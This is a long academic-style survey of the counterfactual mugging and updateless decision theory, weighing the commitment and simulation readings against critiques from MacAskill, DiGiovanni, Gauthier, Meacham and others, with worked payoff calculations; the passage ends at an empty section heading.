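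Some philosophers hold that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the physical world, in which case the principle would never apply. MacAskill replies that an agent gives probability 1 to whatever it counts as evidence. He adds that one could write a similar principle for agents that are nearly certain.

In MacAskill's main example, the agent can lose far more than $100. The last person left in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the person slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated this person, and put the bomb in the left box if and only if she predicted that the person would take the right one. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", and the person can see the bomb in the left box. CDT and EDT both recommend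 paying $100 for the right box. MacAskill argues that an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death, because it reasons that if its algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have returned "left" too, and there would be no bomb.

The FDT agent's policy looks excellent when judged from before the prediction. An agent with a policy of taking the left box loses nothing unless the predictor errs, which has a probability of 1 in 10²⁴, while a policy of taking the right box almost always costs $100. The left box is better unless burning to death is worse than losing 10²⁶ dollars. One commenter, who had edited a related paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked, compared MacAskill's verdict to calling people morons for boarding a plane that crashed. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the person in MacAskill's story can see the bomb, while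 the passengers didn't know that the plane would crash.

The story also doesn't say what the simulation saw. If the predictor showed it a left box with no bomb, it would have taken the left box at no cost, and the predictor would have left the bomb out. A person who sees a bomb must then be in the one case where the predictor erred. Her response to seeing a bomb played no part in the prediction, so an updateless agent would also take the right box and live. The two camps disagree about this case only if the simulation also saw a bomb.

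MacAskill also criticises judging acts by the prior. He imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones but, having tasted both, prefers hummus. He argues that avocado is the better choice by her prior, which is absurd. The objection fails, as Demski explained in a reply beneath the critique, because an updateless agent chooses a policy, and eating whichever sandwich she turns out to like has a higher expected value under the prior than eating avocado regardless. As in Dai's urn example, the updateless agent learns from what it sees in the ordinary way.

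This does not answer MacAskill's more general objection that there is little reason to assess a decision-maker by how well she does in possible worlds that she isn't in. Demski replied that nobody should pose a decision problem without some idea of how agents come to face it, because that account supplies the probabilities by which their performance should be judged. This is a reasonable rule for comparing designs for agents, but the agent facing the bomb already knows how she got there and which outcome occurred.

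According to MacAskill, defenders of FDT confuse two questions: which act is right, and which sort of agent it is best to be. He would apply causal decision theory to both. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. MacAskill thinks betrayal can be the right act there even though a cooperator is the right sort of person to be. Applied to the mugging, the same reasoning would make refusing to pay the right act after tails, even though being disposed to pay was better before the toss. MacAskill denies that this makes anything both rational and irrational, because the act and the disposition are different. A payer can agree with all of this and still ask why the two should be judged by different standards.

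### Standing after the toss

Anthony DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, gives a reason for the difference. His main subject is *anthropics*, the study of what people should infer from facts about their own place in the world, and he defends agents that update on such facts and then follow EDT. Critics object that these agents would accept a series of bets that together lose money for certain. DiGiovanni replies that an EDT agent picks the best act available to it at the time. Before the bets begin, the agent may be able to commit to a policy, and it will do so if that helps. If it has made no commitment, different acts are available later, and it should pick the best of those.

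DiGiovanni draws the same distinction for the mugging. An agent that can commit itself before the toss should commit to paying, while an agent that is "born into" the problem, after the coin has landed, should not pay. He sees these verdicts as consistent because the two agents have different options. An agent that still has a decision to make did not bind itself earlier, and he sees no reason for it to decide as though it were still in that earlier position. The world in which the coin fell the other way had equal weight before the toss, but now it "simply doesn't exist". He finds a precedent in Brian Hedden's defence of *time-slice rationality*, the view that what it is rational for someone to do now depends on their present state of mind, and not on how it fits with their earlier states.

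A commenter objected that agents who expect to face such problems will want to make themselves updateless, so in the long run nearly all agents may descend from ones that did. If updating is correct, the commenter asked, why will almost nobody be doing it? DiGiovanni answered that predecessors had bound those agents, but none had bound him. The commenter then argued that DiGiovanni at fifteen would have resolved to be updateless if he had known about the idea. Since his ignorance was a historical accident, the commenter asked why the adult shouldn't correct it by acting as if he had made the resolution. DiGiovanni replied that there is a mistake to correct only from the standpoint of a hypothetical predecessor, "but that's just not my perspective".

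He acknowledges that he cannot show someone is wrong to hold, as a basic principle, that decisions should be the best ones under some prior. He simply doesn't share the principle, and maximising expected value by his current beliefs appeals to him strongly in its own right. He does have an answer to the charge that updating is self-defeating. An updating agent can commit itself whenever it sees a benefit, so it misses only the benefits of commitments it never had the chance to make. In Nesov's mugging, that benefit is $10,000 in a branch that did not happen.

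### The pull towards two boxes

Carlsmith agrees that Guaranteed Payoffs is attractive in the abstract, but thinks that people who take one box in Newcomb's problem should be wary of it. One of the best arguments for taking both boxes is that a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise it whatever was inside. The friend is applying Guaranteed Payoffs. In Carlsmith's version, a predictor who died long ago left the boxes in the attic. Someone brings down the opaque box, opens it, and finds either a million dollars or nothing. The other box, with $1,000 in it, is still upstairs. Fetching it cannot make the million disappear, so it seems silly not to go back up. But the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for people who think like this.

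The argument doesn't move a CDT agent, which takes both boxes and keeps the $100 for the same reason. It is more awkward for people who refuse to pay but follow EDT, as DiGiovanni does. An EDT agent takes only the opaque box when it can't see inside, even though it would take both if it could see inside, whether the box held a million or nothing. It therefore can't object to paying the predictor merely on the ground that paying is the worse act once all the facts are known, because the same is true of taking one box.

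An EDT agent can still take one box and refuse to pay without contradicting itself, because Guaranteed Payoffs applies only when the decision-maker is certain of the outcomes. She is certain after tails, but not in front of a closed box. The agent does have to accept that looking into the box should change its mind, whatever it sees there. Carlsmith doesn't treat a violation of Guaranteed Payoffs as decisive against a theory, and he suspects that some of the dispute is about which acts to call "rational".

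### What still lies ahead in the tree

Economists had already argued about a related question in the 1980s. They draw a sequence of decisions as a tree that branches at *choice nodes*, where the agent acts, and at *chance nodes*, where uncertainty is resolved. Each path ends in an outcome. Peter Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, required an agent to behave at any choice node as it would if the part of the tree still ahead were the whole problem. How the agent got there, and what might have happened instead, should make no difference. Economists call this requirement *consequentialism*, in a narrower sense than the word has in ethics. Hammond still worked with it in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (2022).

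*Betweenness Satisfying Preferences and Dynamic Choice* (Gul and Lantto, 1990) shows that this view, combined with an assumption about planning, implies the *independence axiom*, the central assumption of expected utility theory. Take an agent who chooses lottery p over lottery q when these are the only options. Then put the same choice behind a chance node, so that the agent gets to make it with probability a and otherwise receives a third lottery, r. If the agent does get to choose, it has the same options ahead as before, so it must still choose p. Suppose also that the agent's plans always follow a single ranking of the overall lotteries they lead to. Then the agent must prefer a lottery that gives p with probability a and r otherwise to one that gives q with probability a and r otherwise, as the independence axiom requires. With two milder conditions, it follows that the agent maximises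 expected utility.

Hammond's requirement seems to support the refuser, because after tails the only outcomes left in the tree are losing $100 and losing nothing. *Consequentialist constructions*, a chapter of the philosopher Edward McClennen's book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), breaks Hammond's principle into several conditions. One of them, *separability*, requires an agent at any point in the tree to rank what remains of its plans as it would if it were starting afresh there. The refuser accepts this condition, and the updateless agent violates it.

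Mark Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, argued that people can reasonably break the rule that only what lies ahead matters. In his best-known example, a mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but would rather toss a coin than choose one of them herself. She tosses, and the child who loses points out that she prefers tossing to choosing, and demands another toss. She refuses, because that child has already had a chance. If only what lies ahead mattered, the child's demand would be reasonable, because the mother again has one treat, two children and a coin. Machina holds that a risk someone has run, but which did not come about, is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", as Gul and Lantto quote him, rather than in the sense of having become irrelevant.

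Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, explain a similar preference, which the economist Peter Diamond described in 1967, by supposing that a 50% chance of a good can be worth more than half as much as the good itself. For example, if having the treat for certain is worth 1 to a child and a 50% chance of it is worth 0.7, the toss provides 1.4 in total and an outright gift provides 1. One might therefore treat "she got it after a fair toss" and "she got it outright" as different outcomes, and so keep Hammond's requirement. Bradley and Stefánsson leave open whether to redescribe the outcomes this way or give up the usual rules for comparing them. Gul and Lantto are less persuaded by the mother's case, which they think depends on fairness in sharing out something indivisible and may have little bearing on how a rational agent handles uncertainty.

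In Machina's example, a branch that didn't happen matters because it changes what the present outcomes are worth. The treat goes to the same child either way, but giving it to her is better because the other child had a chance. This doesn't help the payer in the mugging, where losing $100 after tails is as bad as it would be if the predictor had never tossed a coin. Nor can the predictor tell an agent that refuses that it has had its chance. Such an agent never had a chance at the $10,000, since it would have received nothing after heads either.

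In the mugging, the connection is reversed, because a payoff elsewhere in the tree depends on the present act. Let V be the value of whatever follows heads. In an ordinary tree, V is the same whatever the agent does after tails. A plan to pay is then worth ½V − $50 and a plan to refuse is worth ½V, so refusing is better by $50 whatever V is. The agent would also refuse if it ignored heads and considered only the $100. In the mugging, V is $10,000 if the agent pays after tails and $0 if it refuses. V therefore no longer cancels when the plans are compared, and paying is worth $4,950 while refusing is worth $0.

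This also undermines the usual method of solving a tree, known as *folding back*. The method starts at the last choice nodes, replaces each with the value of its best act, and works towards the beginning. After tails the best act is to refuse, which is worth $0. The predictor foresees this, so heads is worth $0 too. Folding back therefore values the whole tree at $0, although a plan worth $4,950 was available from the start. In an ordinary tree, an expected utility maximiser gets the same result by folding back as by choosing the best overall plan.

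Hammond's work is therefore weaker support for the refuser than it appears. In his trees, the outcome at the end of a path does not depend on what the agent would do on some other path. An agent that maximises expected utility can therefore satisfy separability and also carry out its best plan, so by its own earlier judgement it loses nothing by following the rule. In the mugging, it cannot do both. A refuser can still keep separability on the ground that money in the heads branch is no use to anyone after tails, but that is the judgement Leong's refuser started with.

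McClennen gave up separability and thought an agent could rationally carry out a plan it had adopted, even when it would choose differently starting afresh. The mother in Machina's example has also really tossed the coin and settled how to share the treat. But Nesov's agent has adopted no plan, and first hears of the bargain when the predictor asks for the money.

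## The view that updatelessness is only commitment to a policy

On the *commitment reading*, an agent pays after tails because paying is part of the policy it would have chosen before the toss, and its payment affects no other branch. The $10,000 matters only because it made the policy attractive before the toss. People reason this way without any strange beliefs about control. For example, someone who decides in the evening to get up early, and does so despite the warm bed, doesn't think that getting up affects the previous evening.

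The reading can also explain by ordinary causes why committed agents do well. In one version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are transparent and the first holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $1,000,000 in the second box if it predicts that the agent would take only that box on seeing it full. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) calculate that an agent that always takes both boxes can expect $11,000. If it bound itself in advance to leave the $1,000 whenever the second box was full, it could expect $990,010. The commitment changes the agent before the predictor examines it, which explains the higher payoff without claiming that taking one box puts the money there.

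### Binding oneself once

An agent can't foresee every predictor it might meet and make a separate promise for each. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (Stastny 2023) describes a single *meta-commitment* that covers them all. The agent commits to do, in any later problem, whatever it would have wanted to commit to if it had known about the problem when it made the meta-commitment. An agent that started with decision theory X thereby becomes *Son of X*. A supporter of X needs no new principle to accept this change, because making the commitment is the best act by X's own standard.

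Son of CDT and Son of EDT can still disagree. Suppose the predictor made its prediction last week, the agent bound itself yesterday, and the coin landed tails today. The agent must work out what its original theory would have recommended yesterday. Let p be the probability, as of yesterday, that the predictor had already predicted payment. A CDT agent treats p as the same whichever way it binds itself. Binding itself to pay is worth ½ × p × $10,000 − $50, and binding itself to refuse is worth ½ × p × $10,000. Refusing is better by $50 whatever p is, so Son of CDT refuses to pay.

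An EDT agent treats binding itself to pay as evidence about last week's prediction, because a predictor that knew the agent well could have foreseen the commitment. If this evidence raises p by q, the agent gains $5,000 × q − $50. This is positive whenever q is above 0.01, so Son of EDT pays.

| When the agent binds itself | Son of CDT | Son of EDT | Dai's rule, with a prior from before the toss |
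|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction and the toss | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| After the prediction, before learning how the coin fell | Refuses | Pays | Pays |
| After learning that the coin fell tails | Refuses | Refuses | Pays |

The bottom row includes agents that never had a chance to commit. As Stastny points out, the meta-commitment gives them no reason to pay.

### Why choosing a policy is not enough

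MacDermott and colleagues draw decision problems as causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. They pair each variable with a second variable that fixes how it behaves. For the agent's decision D, the second variable is the agent's decision rule R, which in these problems is the same as its policy. An accurate prediction depends on R.

An ordinary CDT agent compares acts by E[U | do(D), O], the expected utility of setting D to a given act, given the agent's observation O. An updateless agent compares rules by E[U | do(R)], which does not condition on O.

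The agent has to compare rules instead of acts and also stop taking its observation as given. If it makes only the first change, it counts the $100 in the mugging but not the $10,000, and refuses, just as it would if it were comparing acts. MacDermott and colleagues find it difficult even to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule makes a difference while the agent still conditions on what it has seen.

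The slogan "follow the best policy" therefore leaves out the controversial step. An agent that chooses now as it *would* have chosen before the toss has to set aside the result, which it already knows. An agent that really chose its policy before the toss never had to do this, because there was no result yet. The commitment reading gets much of its appeal from cases where the agent really made a commitment, rather than only imagining one.

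### Reasons to keep to a plan

Philosophers were arguing about whether people should carry out a plan when doing so leaves them worse off long before Dai's post. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) imagines a farmer whose crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. The neighbour will help with the harvest only if the farmer sincerely assures him of help in return. But the farmer is about to retire to Florida, and once his own crops are in he will gain nothing by helping. If he judges each act only by its consequences, he knows he won't help, so he can't sincerely say he will, and he harvests alone. Gauthier concludes that people should judge ways of deliberating by their results, including the assurances they make possible, and that an act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

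Gauthier applies this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A rich scholar will pay someone a million dollars at midnight if she then sincerely intends to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin will make her ill for a day. By morning she either has the money or doesn't, so Kavka thought that drinking could not be rational. Gauthier answers that for a million dollars it would be worth spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in one's mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin at eight. Deciding to drink it earns the same money without the night on the couch. This is perhaps the best argument for the commitment reading. If it is worth using a device that forces an act, it seems worth performing the act without the device.

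However, Gauthier adds a condition that the mugging doesn't meet. He holds that a rational agent cannot commit itself to an act if it believes the act would leave it worse off than making no commitment. The farmer and the toxin drinker are both still better off after they do what they committed to do. The agent in the mugging pays only after tails, and it is then $100 poorer than if it had never committed itself. MacIntosh (2022) attributes to Gauthier a matching principle that carrying out an intention is irrational for anyone who expects to end up worse off than if they had never formed it, which implies that the agent should refuse to pay.

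Gauthier earlier held a view more favourable to paying. Parfit (2001) describes someone who keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave another person. The victim turns himself into someone who ignores threats, reasonably expecting this to protect him. In a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier once accepted that the victim should ignore even this threat, though it means death, because the disposition had been good to acquire. According to Parfit, Gauthier later required that acquiring the disposition must actually have made one's life go better. The agent in the mugging should pay on the earlier view, since a disposition to pay was worth $4,950 in advance, but should refuse on the later one.

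A payer could reply that the commitment did make things better by giving the agent an even chance of $10,000. Perhaps a chance is a benefit even when nothing comes of it. But someone who thinks heads no longer matters once the coin lands tails will think the chance of winning on heads no longer matters either, so the reply doesn't avoid the original disagreement.

McClennen's theory of *resolute choice* has a similar problem. A resolute agent adopts the plan that is best as a whole and lets it guide its later choices. A *sophisticated* agent instead predicts what it will want later and considers only plans it would then be willing to carry out. McClennen discusses the objection that people can make resolutions but not keep them, so a resolute plan was never really available. He answers that the later self has an incentive to keep to the plan when this works out best for both the earlier and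 the later self. That may be true of a person on a diet, but it isn't true of the agent that has seen tails, because keeping to the plan now only costs it money.

Meacham (2010) comes closest to Dai. Despite its title, *Binding and Its Consequences* argues against using binding to defend a decision theory. Its main example comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one at a time. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 to her, but if she takes infinitely many pieces she is expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking each piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others, so she takes them all and ends up at −9.

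If Eve could bind herself, she would take some large finite number of pieces and stop. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne therefore blame her inability to bind herself rather than the theory she follows. Meacham objects that this shows only that she would do better in a different situation. Omniscience would also help her, but nobody excuses a theory's bad advice by pointing out that an omniscient agent wouldn't need it.

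He proposes a rule that gives better advice to agents who can't bind themselves. *Cohesive decision theory* scores a complete strategy s by

CoEU(s) = Σ c₀(w, given s) · u₀(w), summed over possible worlds w,

where c₀ stands for the agent's initial probabilities and u₀ for its initial utilities. The agent then performs whichever act the best strategy assigns to its present situation. It needs no willpower, and it need not have made a plan or a commitment, which Meacham notes as a difference from Gauthier and McClennen. If its initial probabilities allowed for the mugging with a fair coin, the evidential version of the rule pays.

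Some people asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by its initial probabilities instead of its current ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by current probabilities, asking this assumes the standard theory is right. That is fair, but he then has to rely on his theory's verdicts in particular cases, and some are awkward. For example, an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar would do best to go there and not drink. According to cohesive decision theory, she should therefore go to the bar, even though she expects to start drinking once she arrives.

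### Cooperating with a past self

A recent proposal drops the claim that paying is rational. Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* starts from the fact that everyone thinks it is sometimes good to bind oneself in advance. Schmied suggests making one general promise at once, the "great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. *Commitment theory* is the study of what this promise covers. Someone who keeps the promise may think paying is irrational and still pay, out of something like loyalty to, or cooperation with, a past self.

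Schmied tests this view on a version of MacAskill's bomb case in which the predictor tried to foresee how the person would react to seeing a bomb, and got it wrong. The committed person panics, cries, reaches for the safe box, and finally takes the bomb because he cannot betray his past self. FDT also recommends taking the bomb. Schmied argues that a reader can at least imagine someone taking it out of honour, whereas taking it to make a visible bomb not be there sounds absurd.

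Schmied calls the great commitment good by definition, but it covers every commitment that *would have been* good, including ones the agent needed to make before a prediction that is already in the past. A CDT agent has no reason to promise that much today, since today's promise can't cause last week's prediction. By its own standard, it should make the narrower promise that turns it into Son of CDT. Schmied replies that the difference hardly affects human beings, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough for it to matter. This is probably true of people, but the predictors in these thought experiments can be arbitrarily accurate.

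Schmied doesn't think the reframing succeeds, because he thinks nobody can avoid metaphysics. A companion post, *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, argues that commitment explains FDT's advice except in cases where an agent has no time to commit itself, such as when someone blackmails an AI the moment it is created. In those cases, according to the post, FDT's advice needs a further claim about what is real.

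One commenter under that post thought that poker was a counterexample. Good players sometimes fold at random, and a player who rolls "fold" will fold, even in a single game against a stranger, without any theory about other branches. But when the equilibrium strategy mixes folding and raising, both have the same expected value against an opponent who also plays the equilibrium, so the player loses nothing on average by obeying the dice. Someone who obeys the policy in the mugging loses $100, which weakens the comparison.

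### How much of the dispute is verbal

Carlsmith suspects that people who agree on everything else are arguing only about the word "rational". In the case of Parfit's hitchhiker, they agree that it is better to be someone who will pay the driver, that anyone who can bind themselves to pay should do so, and that a CDT or EDT agent heading for the desert should turn itself into a payer if it can. They disagree about whether paying in the city is rational, or is an irrational act that comes from a disposition it is rational to have. Carlsmith leans towards thinking that there are no objective facts about what is rational, and he doesn't find the question of which description is right very interesting.

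This seems right for agents that bind themselves before the prediction and the toss, as in the top row of the table, where every theory leads to the same payment. Schwarz would describe the payment differently again, though the description doesn't affect how much money anyone gets. He says that agents who have bound themselves to take one box in Newcomb's problem don't *decide* to take one box when the time comes, but only carry out their plan.

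The word "rational" can still matter to someone who has no device to bind her and must rely on her own judgement. Gauthier points out that a person can't sincerely intend to do something if she expects to have good reason not to do it and to act on that reason. If she thinks that drinking the toxin would be irrational, she may be unable to form the intention, and so lose the million. An artificial agent that can rewrite its own program doesn't face this obstacle.

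Updateless theories disagree about what to do in Carlsmith's twin case. MacDermott and colleagues compare six theories and find that an updateless CDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem, whether the boxes are closed or transparent, but still betrays its twin because, in their model, physically changing its own rule doesn't change the twin's. An FDT agent cooperates because it treats the twin's rule as following logically from its own, and an updateless EDT agent cooperates too. With Carlsmith's payoffs, two updateless CDT agents would get $1,000 each, while two FDT agents or two updateless EDT agents would get $1,000,000 each. A CDT agent could also get the million by binding itself before anyone copied it, since the copy would inherit the commitment. Once the copy exists, the agent has no causal reason to bind itself.

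A defender of the commitment reading can therefore stop talking about influence, but still needs some relation other than causation if agents are to cooperate in cases like this, and evidence is enough. MacDermott and colleagues think that updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because the two seem to disagree only about problems that philosophers suspect are badly posed, such as the smoking lesion. Updateless EDT also needs only ordinary probabilities, whereas nobody can yet say how an FDT agent would work out what follows from changing a logical fact. An agent that judges commitments by evidence therefore loses very little if we drop the talk of influence, but one that judges them by what they cause gives up the million in the twin case and pays the predictor in fewer situations.

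The readings can also differ over timing. An agent that made a real commitment knows when it did so and what it believed then, but an agent that follows an imaginary commitment has to choose a standpoint, and Carlsmith asks how far back it should go. Few adults would want to follow the policy they would have chosen as children, when they may have been ignorant and held a religion they have since rejected. Meacham prefers to start from the probabilities the agent should have had with no evidence, though perhaps nobody has ever been in that position. The branch-influence reading doesn't avoid this problem if it relies on Dai's rule, which also needs a prior.

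The commitment reading has an advantage when the predictor uses a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose it asks for $100 if the trillionth digit of π is even, and would have paid $10,000 if the digit were odd. Once the agent knows that the digit is even, the other branch is impossible, and Stastny thinks it makes no sense to care about what happens there. An agent that committed to paying while it still gave each answer a probability of one half can pay without caring about impossible worlds. It is keeping to a policy that had an expected value of $4,950 under its beliefs at the time.

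## The view that you may be the predictor's simulation

On the *simulation reading*, an agent that hears "tails" should pay because it may be the copy that the predictor runs to find out what the agent would do. Suppose the predictor makes an exact copy of the agent, tells it that the coin fell tails, and watches its response. The copy has the agent's memories and hears the same words, so the agent can't tell whether it is the original, who loses $100 by paying, or the copy, whose answer decides whether the original gets $10,000.

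A CDT agent can accept this argument without any prior commitment, because the copy's answer causes the payout in the ordinary sense. Hearing "tails" no longer rules out heads, since the copy also hears "tails" and may hear it when the real coin has fallen heads. The agent can therefore agree with the refuser that only the real world matters, not unrealised branches, and still pay.

Cooper and colleagues contrast this with theories such as FDT, in which one choice settles both the payment and the prediction. On the simulation reading, the agent can affect only one of the two and doesn't know which. They mention the computer scientist Scott Aaronson and the statistician Radford Neal among those who had suggested the idea for Newcomb's problem. In that problem, an agent that thinks it is equally likely to be the original or the copy expects ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 more from taking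 one box than from taking both.

### Counting the positions

The probability that the agent is the copy depends on when the predictor runs one. Suppose the predictor tosses the coin first and runs a copy only after heads, since it needs no prediction after tails. Exactly one being then hears "tails" whichever way the coin falls, so the agent should assign a probability of ½ to being the copy. The expected gain from paying is ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, which is also the expected value of the plan to pay before the toss.

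The predictor could instead run its copy before the toss and tell it "tails" however the real coin later lands. An agent who hears "tails" may then be the copy before a toss that lands heads, the copy before a toss that lands tails, or the original after tails. In the second position, its answer has no effect because the predictor will ask the original for money anyway. If the agent gives the three positions equal weight, paying gains an average of ($10,000 + $0 − $100) / 3 = $3,300, so paying is still better, though by less than before.

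Not everyone would count the positions equally. This second version has the same structure as the Sleeping Beauty problem, which Adam Elga published in 2000. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once after heads and twice after tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin fell heads? *Halfers* answer ½, because she was certain to wake and seems to have learned nothing about the coin. *Thirders* answer ⅓, because a third of the expected wakings follow heads. They disagree about *self-locating* belief, which is belief about where or who one is within a world, and not only about which world is real. In the mugging, a thirder gives each position ⅓. A halfer gives ½ to being the copy with heads to come and ¼ to each of the others.

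At Nesov's stakes, a thirder and a halfer who follow CDT would both pay, but with a smaller prize they can disagree. If the predictor offers only $60 after heads, a plan to pay loses $20 on average. The thirder calculates ($60 − $100) / 3, a loss of about $13, and refuses. The halfer calculates ½ × $60 − ¼ × $100, a gain of $5, and accepts a bargain it would have turned down before the toss.

Conitzer showed in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017) that this holds more widely, in decision problems that are *additive*, meaning roughly that each act adds its own amount to the total. In these problems, a CDT agent that reasons as a thirder always maximises its overall expected payout, and a halfer sometimes does not. In the mugging, for example, 1.5 beings on average hear "tails", and the thirder's figure of $3,300 is the whole plan's value of $4,950 divided by 1.5.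 Because the thirder's figure is always the plan's value divided by the average number of decisions, the two have the same sign.

EDT agents need the opposite belief. An EDT agent assumes that its copy will make the same choice it does, so it already counts the full result of the policy from each position. If it is also a thirder, it counts the loss after tails twice. The table gives the gain from paying $100 in the version with three positions, to the nearest dollar.

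| How the agent judges | Prize of $10,000 | Prize of $150 | Prize of $60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the plan, before the toss | $4,950 | $25 | −$20 |
| CDT, thirder | $3,300 | $17 | −$13 |
| CDT, halfer | $4,975 | $50 | $5 |
| EDT, thirder | $3,267 | −$17 | −$47 |
| EDT, halfer | $4,950 | $25 | −$20 |

In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski concluded that the correct self-locating beliefs depend on whether one prefers CDT or EDT. This is awkward for the simulation reading, because how likely I am to be a copy seems to be a question about the world, and it would be odd if the answer depended on my decision rule. An agent that picks its beliefs because they reproduce the best advance plan already treats that plan as the standard, which the refuser disputes.

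### Predictors that are not exact copies

Few predictors or lookalikes are exact copies of an agent. Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent facing inexact copies can still always find reasonable self-locating beliefs that support the best advance policy.

In this framework, the agent chooses a policy, which here is just the probability p of doing a certain act. The parts of the world that respond to this policy are its *dependants*. A *dependence function* F gives the probability F(p) that a dependant does the corresponding act. For an exact copy, F(p) = p. For a Newcomb predictor that is right 75% of the time, F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p. F describes how strongly the dependant responds, whether through simulation, resemblance or something else.

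The agent then spreads its belief over the positions by *generalised thirding*, which gives each position a probability equal to its share of the expected number of decisions. A policy is *ratifiable* if an agent that expects to follow it everywhere else cannot gain by acting differently in its current position. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the best advance policy is ratifiable for an agent that uses generalised thirding when every dependant is an exact copy.

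The simplest way to extend this result is to treat anything that depends on the agent's decision as if it ran copies of the agent. The 75% predictor, for example, could toss a coin. On heads, it would simulate the agent and fill the box only if the simulation took one box. On tails, it would fill the box at random. A thirder in front of the boxes then has a ⅓ chance of being the simulation, so taking one box gains ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667 per decision. The expected number of decisions is 1.5, which makes the total gain $499,000, the same as the advantage of one-boxing when judged in advance.

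Cooper and colleagues' main example is harder. Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and each can cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a drug that makes her forget, and faces the choice twice. She counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does, and 2 if neither does. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

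F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

Dorothea can imagine that Theodora runs three simulations of her on each waking, then copies the majority choice with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. This works out to exactly F(p). There are six simulated Dorotheas and one real Dorothea, so she assigns probability 6/7 to being simulated. Her best advance policy is to cooperate with probability about 0.88, and CDT accepts that policy given these beliefs.

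An exact model of this kind exists only if the dependence function is a polynomial that one can write without negative coefficients. Some simple functions fail this test, such as F(p) = 4p(1 − p), for which the dependant certainly acts when p is ½ and never acts when p is 0. A dependant that sees only N sampled acts must do nothing when all N are refusals, because that is what it sees when p is 0. But when p is ½, all N are refusals with probability 1/2ᴺ, so the dependant can't be certain to act.

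Other functions need approximations. If F is continuous, Dorothea can imagine Theodora running more and more simulations, which match F increasingly closely. Some policies that CDT accepts in these models approach the best advance policy. If F is also *differentiable*, meaning roughly that it has no jumps or corners, she only needs to match its slope near the policy she expects to follow. In a second version of the story, F contains a square root and the best policy is always to cooperate. Dorothea can treat each waking of Theodora as one simulation, and assign probability ⅓ to being herself and ⅔ to being one of the two wakings. Given these probabilities, the expected gain from cooperating is ⅔ × 1.2 − ⅓ × 1.6, or about 0.27.

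*Generalised generalised thirding* removes the imaginary simulations altogether. The agent gives each dependant a weight ρ, and a rule τ that translates the agent's act into a probability of each act by the dependant. Together these must reproduce the slope of the dependence function. If the agent shifts its policy a small fraction ε of the way towards some act a, the dependant's behaviour must shift by

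ε × ρ × (τ(a) − F(p)),

ignoring terms much smaller than ε. The probability of being a dependant in a given position is then proportional to its weight multiplied by the expected number of times the position occurs.

Cooper and colleagues prove that, if the dependence functions are differentiable, CDT with these beliefs accepts a policy exactly when no small shift towards any act would raise the policy's advance expected value. The policy with the highest advance expected value always passes this test, because no shift can raise that value.

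### Bad policies that also pass

CDT can accept other policies too. In the first version of the twins' story, it accepts three: never cooperating, worth about 2.08 to Dorothea; cooperating with probability of about 0.36, worth about 1.68; and cooperating with probability of about 0.88, worth about 2.19. The second is the worst of all her possible policies, but the curve of value against probability is flat at its lowest point, so a small shift in probability barely changes the value.

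In response to *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Dai gave an example with no randomising. A forgetful driver passes two identical exits and can't tell at either one whether it is the first. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second 0, and driving past both 2, so the driver should keep going. But a driver who expects to leave at every exit will reason that this must be the first, and that driving on would only lead to leaving at the second and getting 0. The driver therefore leaves and gets 1. Dai called this reasoning "obviously crazy" and pointed out that his first version of UDT already gives the right answer. Demski then withdrew the claim that the theories are equivalent.

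The same thing can happen in the mugging if the predictor runs two copies of the agent after heads and awards the prize only if both copies pay. Suppose the agent expects to refuse. If it is a copy, paying won't win the prize because the other copy will refuse. If it is the original, paying costs $100, so it refuses either way. CDT permits refusing, a policy worth $0, as well as paying, a policy worth $4,950. The simulation reading therefore doesn't always give a CDT agent enough reason to pay.

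Extra copies can also make a bad deal look good. A forum commenter imagined a predictor that asks for $101 after tails and gives $100 after heads, but runs two copies of the agent after heads. The agent is twice as likely to be a copy as the original, so paying seems to gain ⅔ × $100 − ⅓ × $101 = $33, though the plan loses 50 cents on average. If the predictor looks at only one of the copies, this calculation wrongly credits both with the prize, and a careful CDT agent refuses. But if the predictor requires both to pay, a copy that expects the other to pay does cause the $100 prize by paying, so CDT permits either paying or refusing.

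### Where the theorems stop

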